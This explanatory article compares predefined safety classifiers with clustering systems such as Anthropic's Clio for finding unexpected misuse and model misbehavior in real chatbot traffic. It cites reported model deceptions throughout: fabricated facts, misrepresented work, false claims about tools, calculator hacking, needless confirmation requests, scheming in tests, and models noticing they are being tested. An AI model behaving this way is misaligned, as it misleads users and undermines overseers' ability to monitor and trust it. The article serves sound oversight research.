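# Clustering versus predefined classifiers for finding unexpected AI behavior in real conversations

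## Two ways to search conversations that no one can read in full

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), search their users' conversations for signs that people are misusing the assistant or that the assistant itself is misbehaving. They search production traffic, which is the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released system, as opposed to tests that a developer makes up. In one method, staff list the harms they already know about, and a program scores each conversation against the list. In the other, a program groups similar conversations and names each group, and a person looks through the names for anything odd. The methods differ most in how they handle an "unknown unknown", meaning a use or a failure that nobody had thought to look for.

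### Why companies search real traffic

Developers test their models before releasing them, but these tests "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues wrote in *Clio* (2024), a paper from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that each new kind of misbehavior needs a new evaluation, and that somebody has to know what harm to measure before writing one.

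A test can mislead even when it covers the right subject. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's article. First, test writers often choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so the failure rate on the test is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users. Second, models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which can change how they behave. Sheahan (2026) also argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

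There are far too many real conversations for people to read them all. Claude's users were sending millions of messages a day in 2024, according to Tamkin and colleagues. At one minute per conversation, it would take one person more than eight years of full-time work to read a million conversations, roughly the size of the samples that Anthropic and OpenAI have analyzed in published work. Reading them also raises privacy concerns, because people tell these systems things about their health and their employers that they would not want a stranger to read. Some of the material is also distressing to read.

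A company could let software flag suspicious conversations and have people read only those. This is sensible for harms the software can recognize, but a harm that nobody had listed would go unflagged and unread. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that having people review the unflagged conversations brings back the problems of privacy and scale.

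### One conversation, two methods

In an invented example, a person asks an assistant for a short five-star review of a garden hose. The assistant writes the review and adds, in a friendly line of its own, that it has had the same hose for two summers and the hose has never kinked.

A classifier is a program that sorts items into predefined categories. The classifiers discussed here are mostly language models that a company either instructs with a prompt or trains further. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each monitoring for a specific type of harm during the conversation. A predefined classifier can be built with a grader, a language model that receives a written definition and a reply and judges whether the reply fits the definition. Williams and colleagues use a taxonomy, or list of categories, with twenty entries. One covers models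 that claim first-hand experience of the physical world, and a grader with that definition should flag the line about the two summers. It is less clear whether a grader would flag the request itself. The nearest category covers help with illegal but non-violent conduct, and a single request for a hose review, from someone who may well own the hose, gives a grader very little evidence of that.

Bottom-up clustering begins without a list of categories. A language model first answers one question, called the facet, about every conversation, such as what task the user wanted the assistant to do. For the hose conversation, the answer might be "write a positive review of a garden product". Another model converts the answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like map coordinates, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. A clustering algorithm then gathers neighboring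 points into groups. A common one, k-means, places a chosen number of centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Once the groups have formed, a language model reads a sample from each and writes a title for it. Anthropic's system Clio works this way. The hose request might end up under "Write positive reviews of household products", and an analyst who saw that group triple in a week would probably want to know which accounts were behind it. But the line about two summers is lost, because the facet covers only what the user wanted, and the user never asked for that line.

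So each method would catch one half of the conversation and lose the other. The result depends on how the example is set up: a different facet would bring the false claim back, and a twenty-first category for bulk review-writing might catch the request. But somebody would have had to think of the facet or the category first. (A newer approach tries to get around this by asking a language model whether anything at all went wrong in a conversation, with no list to check against.)

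### How to score a search

Prevalence is the share of conversations or replies in which a behavior occurs. It is usually so low that researchers report it per 100,000; one case in 100,000 is 0.001%. When comparing two figures, it matters whether they count conversations or replies. Williams and colleagues count per 100,000 assistant replies. The same behavior would have a higher prevalence if they counted conversations, because a long conversation contains many replies.

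Two further numbers describe how well a method finds what it is after. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, define them for search engines, and the definitions carry over. Let R be the set of true cases and A the set of cases that the method flags. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

Recall is the share of true cases that the method found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain ten true cases, and a classifier flags forty conversations, eight of them correctly. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. The other thirty-two flagged conversations are false positives, and the two true cases it missed are false negatives. Accuracy is of no use when true cases are this rare, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

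Low prevalence reduces precision. A grader that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations produces about a hundred false alarms in this sample. Even if it finds all ten true cases, about ten in eleven of its flags are wrong.

Recall has a worse problem because its denominator, R, includes the cases that nobody found. If a harm has a written definition, staff can label a random sample by hand and estimate how many cases the classifier missed, although at ten in 100,000 the sample has to be very large. An unknown unknown has no definition, so staff can't label or count cases of it. Any claim about how well a method discovers new things therefore has to rest on cases that were found some other way or that researchers planted.

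### Use and behavior, discovery and measurement

The hose conversation was surprising both because the user's request might have been part of a scheme to flood a shop with fake reviews and because the model claimed to own a hose. OpenAI has separate rules for users and models. Its Usage Policies cover how people may use its products, and its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Sheahan gives a borderline case where a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a familiar pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned the user against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. If the user then misled someone with the message, Sheahan would call that human misuse, not AI misbehavior.

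Evidence of an unexpected use is in what people ask for, and it often appears only when requests from many accounts are examined together. To find unexpected model behavior, a grader has to look at the reply and sometimes at the model's reasoning, which the user does not see. For example, Williams and colleagues have a category for claims that a model presents as true although its reasoning indicates that they are false, which would be hard to establish from the reply alone. The remedies also differ, since a company can close an account over a use, while a fault in the model calls for more training or new instructions.

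A taxonomy can blur the difference between what users ask for and what the model does. Williams and colleagues track twenty categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern misalignment, such as inventing a tool's result. Many of the first eleven begin with a user who wanted the content, but all twenty describe something the model did. If a thousand accounts asked for the same forbidden thing and the model refused every time, the graders would correctly count zero, and the figures would not reveal the campaign.

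Discovering that a behavior exists is also a different task from measuring how often it happens. Williams and colleagues do the two in sequence. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real past conversations with an unreleased model writing the next reply. An automated audit first searches the new replies for misbehavior that no category covers. The researchers add whatever it finds to the taxonomy, finalize a grader prompt for every category, and only then measure rates. After release, they run the same graders on production traffic and compare the predicted rates with the observed ones. They separately check whether the taxonomy missed anything important. Even if all twenty predicted rates were exactly right, the taxonomy could still lack an important behavior, because the graders measure only the behaviors it lists.

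Finding a behavior through clustering also doesn't show how common it is. A cluster of 400 conversations is not evidence of 400 cases, because clustering groups conversations that resemble each other on one facet. The cluster will include some conversations without the behavior and leave out others that have it but read quite differently. To measure the rate, somebody has to define the behavior and apply that definition to a representative sample, which means building a classifier.

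### What would count as an answer

With these terms, we can use evidence to compare which method first finds a pattern that nobody had listed, at what prevalence it does so, and what each method misses because of how it works.

"First" and "nobody had listed" both need dates. Once people know about a pattern, they can write a grader for it, run the grader over last year's traffic and find plenty of cases. Those cases don't show whether classifiers would have discovered the pattern. A fair comparison uses the taxonomy as it stood at the time. In one of their studies, Williams and colleagues publicly filed their category list before looking at the outcomes, along with rules for deciding whether a behavior fitted an existing category or counted as new. Most of the evidence on this subject is less systematic and consists of companies' accounts of what they noticed and when. "Surfaces" should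 mean that the method showed a person the pattern in a recognizable form, which excludes a strange conversation inside a group titled "General writing help".

A search can find only what its sample contains, so a behavior's prevalence matters. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behavior needs a true rate of about three in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. A larger sample lowers this minimum rate, but it does not stop a method from missing cases that the sample contains. Williams and colleagues therefore treat sample size and audit sensitivity as separate problems.

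A miss "by construction" is one that would remain if the company kept the same method but used better models to run it. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. This may be a developer testing a page, or it may be one click among thousands in a fraud against advertisers. The single interaction looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that scores interactions one at a time cannot distinguish them.

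A search can miss a failure because its method cannot detect it, but there are other possible reasons. From outside the company, they are easy to confuse. Sometimes nobody ran the method on the relevant traffic. The ChatGPT data in the study by Williams and colleagues exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Anthropic's clustering excludes certain customers, including trusted organizations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data. However good the method, these searches would miss a failure that occurred only in the excluded traffic. Finding it would require more access or a larger budget.

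The method can also work without anyone acting on its output. Tamkin and colleagues describe clusters as leads that need further checking, and Anthropic did not take automated action based on a cluster alone. A small number of authorized staff reviewed the suspicious ones. This protects innocent users from mistaken bans, but it also means that even a cluster with an accurate and alarming title gets no response until someone with the authority to respond opens it and decides that it matters.

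## The case for classifiers built for known harms

Staff decide what a classifier's flag means before the classifier runs, whereas someone has to interpret a cluster after it forms. A company can therefore attach a response to the flag, such as stopping a reply or adding one to a count. Most of the work of building a classifier is making sure it flags what staff intend it to flag.

### From a written policy to a score

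Building a classifier for known harms starts with a policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, scores replies by whether they contain anything the relevant company policy disallows. Because a policy covers many situations, staff divide it into categories and define each one. Williams and colleagues define hate as "abusive, demeaning, or violent content targeting protected classes", which are groups that share a trait such as race or religion. Their harassment category covers abusive, hostile or threatening content that falls outside the hate category, so a slur against a religious group counts only as hate.

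Staff then turn the definition into a program, either by training a small model on labeled examples or by writing a prompt for a grader. Writing a prompt is quicker, but staff still need labeled examples to check whether it works. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two researchers labeled a first set of conversations and discussed their disagreements while developing the classifier. They then labeled a separate set without seeing the classifier's answers. The second set matters because anyone can adjust a prompt until it fits the examples used to develop it.

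To validate a classifier, researchers compare its labels with human ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), a classifier that sorted messages into twelve health-related intents matched a human labeler on 82% of 100 messages. They would have agreed on 17% by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78. Researchers commonly call a kappa above 0.6 substantial agreement.

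Validation can also show that a classifier works poorly. The one in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) labeled users' messages as collaborative or directive, and its kappa against the human majority ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 across tasks. The three human labelers reached only 0.51 among themselves, which suggests the distinction itself was hard to draw.

Rare harms are harder to validate than common intents. In one OpenAI measurement, hate appeared in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 100 replies has less than a 2% chance of containing any. Staff therefore have to add flagged replies to the sample, which gives a good estimate of precision but little information about the cases the classifier missed. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards. They warn that these graders may be imperfect, and they report no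 agreement figures for them.

Many classifiers return a score, and staff choose the threshold above which the classifier flags the text. A lower threshold flags more true cases but also more harmless ones. For a grader that answers only yes or no, the wording of the prompt sets the threshold. Asking whether text is "possibly hateful" will produce more flags than asking whether it is "clearly hateful". A company might sensibly use a strict threshold for blocking replies and a looser one for choosing what people review.

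Finally, the company decides what to score. A random sample is enough to measure how often a harm occurs, but to intervene, the company has to run the classifier on every message as it arrives, as Anthropic does with some of its classifiers. Clustering can't do this because it needs a collection of conversations to form groups. A classifier can act on a single request for help with a violent crime, even if nobody else has ever asked for the same thing.

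False positives matter more when a classifier blocks replies in real time, because each one interrupts someone with a legitimate request. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would block about 1,000 of every million. Companies also combine blocking with other safeguards. OpenAI estimates how often GPT-5.4 itself will produce disallowed content, and expects a lower rate in actual use because other safeguards supplement the model's training.

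### How OpenAI classified a million ChatGPT messages

The best-documented classifiers for production traffic measure ordinary use. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and ran five classifiers on one randomly chosen message from each. One labeled whether the message was part of paid work, and another assigned it to one of 24 topics, which the researchers merged into seven groups. A third sorted messages into "Asking" (seeking information or advice), "Doing" (requesting a piece of work, such as an email) and "Expressing" (neither). A fourth matched messages to a US government list of 332 work activities, and the fifth labeled whether the user seemed satisfied with the reply.

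The first classifier uses a short prompt to judge whether the user's last message seems likely to be related to work, with one example for each answer ("rewrite this HR complaint" for yes and "does ice reduce pimples?" for no). The prompt also includes an instruction not to carry out any instructions in the transcript, which is necessary because the transcript consists largely of instructions to an AI. The classifier also receives the ten preceding messages. Without them, it would be impossible to classify a message such as "10 more", which might be a request for more activities to do with teenagers.

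No one on the research team read any users' messages. This protected privacy but prevented the team from checking the labels against its own data. The team instead validated the prompts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from another chatbot whose users had agreed to release them. Chatterji and colleagues write that the model's labels correlate highly with human ones. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the paper, notes that the validation used only 149 conversations and that the human labelers often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for satisfaction. The topic figure is tolerable for a list of 24 topics, and some of the disagreement disappears when neighboring topics are merged. But the labelers agreed on satisfaction barely more often than chance would predict, so their satisfaction labels are a poor standard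 for judging any classifier.

Once a set of categories is public, other researchers can use it and compare their results. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses the earlier scheme to compare Australian use with global figures, and its labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.715 on 100 conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same main title, applied the scheme to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When they checked the labels by hand, their version of the "Expressing" category, which they defined as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, had a recall of 0.78 but a precision of only 0.35. Users often disclosed something personal before making a request, such as listing their symptoms and then asking what a new medicine does. The classifier labeled many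 of these conversations "Expressing" when the human labeler had categorized them by the request. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their estimate that about a fifth of conversations were expressive as an upper bound.

Chatterji and colleagues also left banned accounts out of their ChatGPT sample. That is reasonable in a study of normal use, but anyone adapting the method to search for misuse would need those accounts most of all.

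### Comparing one model with the next

A fixed definition lets a company measure the same thing repeatedly. Williams and colleagues did this for four models in the GPT-5 series, using samples of production traffic from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives some of their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
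| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hate more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then halved, then doubled. The first jump is unlikely to be due to chance. If each conversation contributed one graded reply, the samples of about 200,000 conversations would have contained roughly 23 cases for GPT-5 and 76 for GPT-5.1.

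OpenAI's ordinary tests use difficult prompts that had tripped up earlier models. The share of hateful replies on these tests fell from 11.7% for GPT-5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4. The rate in production traffic rose from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000, so someone who had only the test results would have wrongly concluded that the problem had halved.

The series doesn't show why a rate changed, because the model and its users can both change between measurements. Deployment simulation helps separate the two. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with GPT-5.4 writing the replies, they got a hate rate of 25.1, between the 17.8 they measured for GPT-5.2 and the 39.0 they later measured for GPT-5.4. The new model probably accounts for part of the increase, and different traffic or flaws in the simulation account for the rest. Rates also vary from week to week under a single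 model. In the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during those weeks may have contributed to it.

A fixed category also lets a company forecast how often a harm will occur and later check that forecast against measurements. In March 2026, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000, so the forecast was about a quarter too low.

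Clustering can't produce such a series if the company clusters each month's conversations afresh. The k-means algorithm places its centers according to the data, so new data produce groups with different boundaries. A group titled "Hostile jokes about immigrants" in April might split in May between "Political jokes" and "Insults". Its share would fall to zero even if users and the model behaved as before.

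Roy Chowdhury and Garimella met a version of this problem when comparing countries. They clustered each country's conversations separately and got 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. They then had to merge the topics into ten themes by matching keywords in the topic titles, and some titles matched more than one theme. The level of grouping changed the figures substantially. Health made up 9.2% of Brazilian conversations as a single cluster and 17.3% as a theme. To compare their results with OpenAI's published figures, they used OpenAI's own 24 topics.

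A company could avoid the problem by keeping the groups from one month and assigning each later conversation to the nearest group. This would make the results consistent from month to month, but the fixed groups would in effect be a predefined classifier whose categories came from clustering.

### When almost every conversation is harmless

Suppose that a harm occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Write $p$ for prevalence, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

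$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00005}{0.9 \times 0.00005 + 0.001 \times 0.99995} \approx 0.043.$$

In a million conversations, the classifier finds 45 of the 50 true cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags are right. If the company banned every flagged account automatically, about 96% of the bans would be mistaken.

A classifier can save human reviewers time even if only 4% of its flags are correct. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random conversations to find one true case, but only about 23 flagged ones. At a minute each, the flags from a million conversations take about 17 hours to read, while reading all million would take more than eight years of full-time work. The main remaining drawback is the loss of privacy, since a stranger reads about 1,000 conversations in which nothing was wrong.

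A second, more careful grader can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it passes 90% of the true cases and 2% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 40 true cases and 20 false ones, a precision of about two-thirds, while overall recall would fall to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two graders' errors are independent. Two language models given the same definition will probably misclassify some of the same conversations, so the real gain would be smaller.

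False positives also distort measured rates. The classifier in the example would report about 104.5 cases per 100,000, of which 4.5 are real. If the harm doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 109, a change that would be easy to miss. OpenAI's hate grader must have a much lower false positive rate. It flagged only 11.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5 replies in total, so its false positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.01%. Someone would have to check the flagged replies to learn how many were real cases.

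### Harms that no category covers

How an unlisted harm gets recorded depends on how the classifiers are combined. Williams and colleagues use twenty graders, each of which checks for one category. A reply with an unforeseen fault can get twenty negative results, the same as a faultless reply. Chatterji and colleagues have their topic classifier choose one of 24 labels, so it gives an unforeseen use whichever label seems closest. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that one of these labels, "Practical Guidance", does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. The labels also include "Other" and "Unclear". A sudden rise in either would be a useful warning, but someone would still have to find out what those conversations contained.

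*Why2Speak* (2026) has a small example of forced labeling. Two people and a classifier sorted 120 items into five types of intervention, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The people could also answer "none", which one did seven times and the other once. The classifier had no such option, so it gave every item one of the five types. A more capable model would have had the same problem, since it would have had to choose from the same five labels.

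Defenders of classifiers can reply, with some justification, that a category can be broad. A grader looking for "deception" might recognize a form of it that nobody had foreseen. Williams and colleagues, for example, use a category for claims that the model's own reasoning contradicts. It covers both an invented court case and an invented bus timetable, so nobody has to list the subjects in advance.

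It is harder to cover new kinds of behavior reliably with a broad category. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 gives some evidence from tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. OpenAI used a general monitor to check the model's reasoning for "sketchiness" and compared the results with those of a grader built for the specific misconduct in each test. The monitor often flagged behavior that the specific grader did not count. It also missed some behavior that the specific grader did count, for example when a model attempted something improper and then admitted it. The tests contained few true cases and did not use production traffic. OpenAI regards the mismatch mainly as a flaw in the evaluation and has withdrawn the test until it can fix it. Still, the result suggests that a broad definition can reduce precision without guaranteeing high recall.

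Even if the grader did flag the new behavior, the count might not reveal it. For GPT-5.4, the four most common forms of misleading behavior that Williams and colleagues track are fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and false statements about tools. Their rates add up to 1,035 per 100,000 replies, though some replies may count more than once. If a single "deception" category combined all four, a new kind of deception at 5 per 100,000 would raise the total by about half a percent, far too little to stand out from the usual weekly variation. A broad category can help by narrowing the search to about 1% of all replies, but someone would still have to read or cluster those replies to discover that a few were unlike the rest.

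For example, after OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-5.1 showed two deceptive behaviors, calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation, the company listed each separately among the deception measures in the GPT-5.4 system card.

Broadening a category also does not help detect harms that are invisible in a single conversation, such as a thousand accounts that each ask for one garden-hose review.

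## The case for clustering without a fixed list

A program that sorted conversations by similarity would put a thousand requests for garden-hose reviews in one group, and the group's size would stand out even if nobody had thought of review campaigns. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio, Anthropic's clustering system, around this advantage. Analysts can start with a broad question, such as what people use Claude for, and refine it as they notice things, "rather than having to know what to look for in advance".

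Clustering also gives analysts much less to read. In one of the paper's worked examples, 100,000 conversations become 1,000 clusters, each with a title of about ten words at most. At five seconds per title, an analyst could read them all in under an hour and a half. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, two accounts that word the same request differently can still end up in the same cluster. A program that matched exact strings of text would have missed some of the abuse that Clio found.

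### From a sample to a map

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Anthropic can draw conversations at random, which gives each one the same weight. It can also draw Claude's replies at random and analyze the conversation up to the latest reply drawn, which favors long conversations because they contain more replies. Analysts can also narrow the sample. Before the 2024 US elections, they had a model pick out conversations related to US politics or voting, then ran Clio only on those.

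Next, Clio extracts the facets. A simple program can count the turns in a conversation, but most facets need a language model. In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences. Its instructions were to leave out names and other identifying details, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and to be specific about harmful subjects.

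A summary can answer the right question and still lose a detail. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing, and the model summarized this as a video about "digital marketing". The change is harmless here, but the model could drop an important detail in the same way.

An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and Clio runs k-means on the lists. If $e_i$ is the embedding for conversation $i$, k-means looks for $k$ centers $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make this sum as small as possible:

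$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert e_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

It tries to minimize the sum of the squared distances from each conversation to its nearest center. The six invented conversations below have two coordinates each instead of 768.

| | Request | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a review of a garden hose | (1, 2) |
| B | Write a review of a lawn sprinkler | (2, 1) |
| C | Write a review of gardening gloves | (3, 3) |
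| D | Fix a Python error | (7, 8) |
| E | Explain a spreadsheet formula | (8, 6) |
| F | Speed up a database query | (9, 7) |

Suppose that $k$ is 2 and the centers start in a bad place, on A and C. B is closer to A, while D, E and F are closer to C, so C, the glove review, starts in a group with three technical questions. Each center then moves to the average position of its group, (1.5, 1.5) for the first and (6.75, 6) for the second. The squared distances now add up to 35.75, and C alone contributes about 23. C is now much closer to the first center, so it switches groups. The centers move to (2, 2) and (8, 7), and the sum falls to 8. No conversation changes groups after that, so the algorithm stops.

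The algorithm grouped the reviews together without a definition of a review. However, it has to assign every conversation to a cluster. A seventh conversation at (5, 1), unlike any of the others, would join the reviews because their center is nearer. This is one reason clustering is weak on rare events.

Tamkin and colleagues describe real conversations as a continuous spread rather than tidy groups, with k-means marking out neighborhoods within it. They increase $k$, the number of clusters, with the size of the sample, sometimes to many thousands, but they do not publish the exact values. Anyone who knew the values could work out how much coordinated activity would be too little to form its own cluster.

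A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. The model is prompted to write titles as specific as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" and to avoid ones like "Help with homework".

Because a run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude looks at batches of about 40 similar clusters, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best category, and renames the categories to fit what they now contain. The number of categories shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels in all, the factor is $(10/1000)^{1/2}$, or one-tenth,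 so the middle level has about 100.

Analysts can browse the result as a tree or as a two-dimensional map with similar clusters close together. They can color the map by language, growth rate or how often safety classifiers flagged the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues imagine an analyst who zooms in on writing tasks, notices a large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (text written to rank highly in search engines), and refers it for review.

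### What the 94% figure measures

To test Clio from end to end, the researchers had Claude write chats on known topics. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, had a model divide these into narrower subjects, and generated 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the chats without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories, and it assigned each cluster to one. This put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

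Clio was less accurate, at 84%, on a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. This is the kind of material that safety staff most need to find. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test chats, and partly to overlapping categories.

Reviewers also checked the separate steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors were in summaries of long conversations about several topics, which left out some requests. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

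These results are good evidence that Clio can map common uses, but much weaker evidence that it can discover something nobody expected. In the 94% test, the researchers supplied the list of categories for the last step, so Clio did not have to identify the categories itself. They also let Clio create its own top-level categories and judged the results by inspection. Most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

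The planted topics were also very common, each making up about 5% of the chats on average. A failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations is a thousand times rarer, and a test set of this size would contain about one example.

Synthetic chats are also tidier than real ones because each starts from a single topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025), human labelers assigned topics to real chats from the public WildChat collection, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58. When people disagree that much about the right topic, 94% accuracy would be hard to interpret.

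The published accuracy figures also cover only facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them for clusters based on Claude's judgments of a model's behavior or a user's emotions, because the 2024 paper did not validate such facets. Clio can cluster conversations by what the model did wrong, but there is much less evidence that it does so accurately than there is for clusters of what users wanted.

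Cost is less of a concern. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Using a small model to read and summarize every conversation accounts for $45, while naming the clusters and building the hierarchy cost less than $4. A predefined grader also has to read every conversation, so clustering a sample should cost only a little more than running a single grader over it with the same small model.

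### Privacy layers, and the runs that drop them

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, analysts see the clusters but not the conversations. Four layers of protection are meant to keep private details out of what they see. The model that summarizes each conversation omits identifying information. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that writes each cluster's title and description is also instructed to leave out private details. Another model then audits each title and description on a five-point scale, where 1 means the text could identify an individual and 5 means it contains nothing specific.

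Anthropic has not published the minimum cluster sizes, but the paper's appendices give the audit threshold as 3, the score for text that might narrow a person's identity to a few thousand people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditing model scored about 10% of the raw conversations 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no cluster description scored 3 or below.

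Outside researchers have reached different conclusions about how far to trust these layers. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats to show that a deliberate attack can defeat all the layers at once. In 2026, Anthropic engaged privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and in response Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

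Higher minimums protect users but make small, new patterns harder to see. If one account requested 500 fake reviews, those requests would not appear as a separate cluster in a research run, because the cluster would contain too few accounts. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities under one title.

Safety runs drop the minimum sizes and the audit of cluster descriptions, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio". The spammer with one account could form a visible cluster in a safety run, and staff could then find and close the account. But Anthropic ran its privacy tests on the research version, so they are not evidence about the safety version.

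### Earlier and later systems

Before Clio, Nomic, an AI company, and researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington had built similar tools for general text, as Tamkin and colleagues note. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) describes the university researchers' system, LLooM, which extracts concepts from a collection of texts and writes explicit criteria for what each concept includes. LLooM might return "Criticism of Feminism" where older topic-finding programs might return the keywords "feminist, feminism". Someone could later use the criteria as a predefined classifier.

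Anthropic published Clio's prompts but not its code, and others have built their own versions. One developer walks through a simplified one in *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data*. Google researchers built another, Simple-Clio, to compare with Urania, their own system. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, set out to replace Clio's layers of instructions and filters with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. A system $M$ has this property if, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one conversation and any set of possible outputs $E$,

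$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, adding or removing any one conversation hardly changes what the system is likely to publish. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it places the cluster centers, counts the conversations in each cluster and selects keywords. It then writes each description from the keywords alone. This guarantee prevents the system from reliably publishing a pattern found in only one conversation.

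In practice, Urania can also lose common patterns. Liu and colleagues ran both systems on a public collection of chats and measured what share of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found. As they tightened the privacy settings, that share fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, though, a language model judge preferred Urania's summaries to Simple-Clio's in 64% of comparisons. Someone who judged the systems by how well their summaries read could miss that most of the topics had disappeared.

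The same judge rated how well each system's summaries described the original conversations, and both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Those ratings may be harsh, since a Simple-Clio summary has to cover about 150 conversations. But they are a useful check on Clio's high accuracy scores, because a cluster title can be correct for nearly every conversation in the cluster and still convey very little about any of them.

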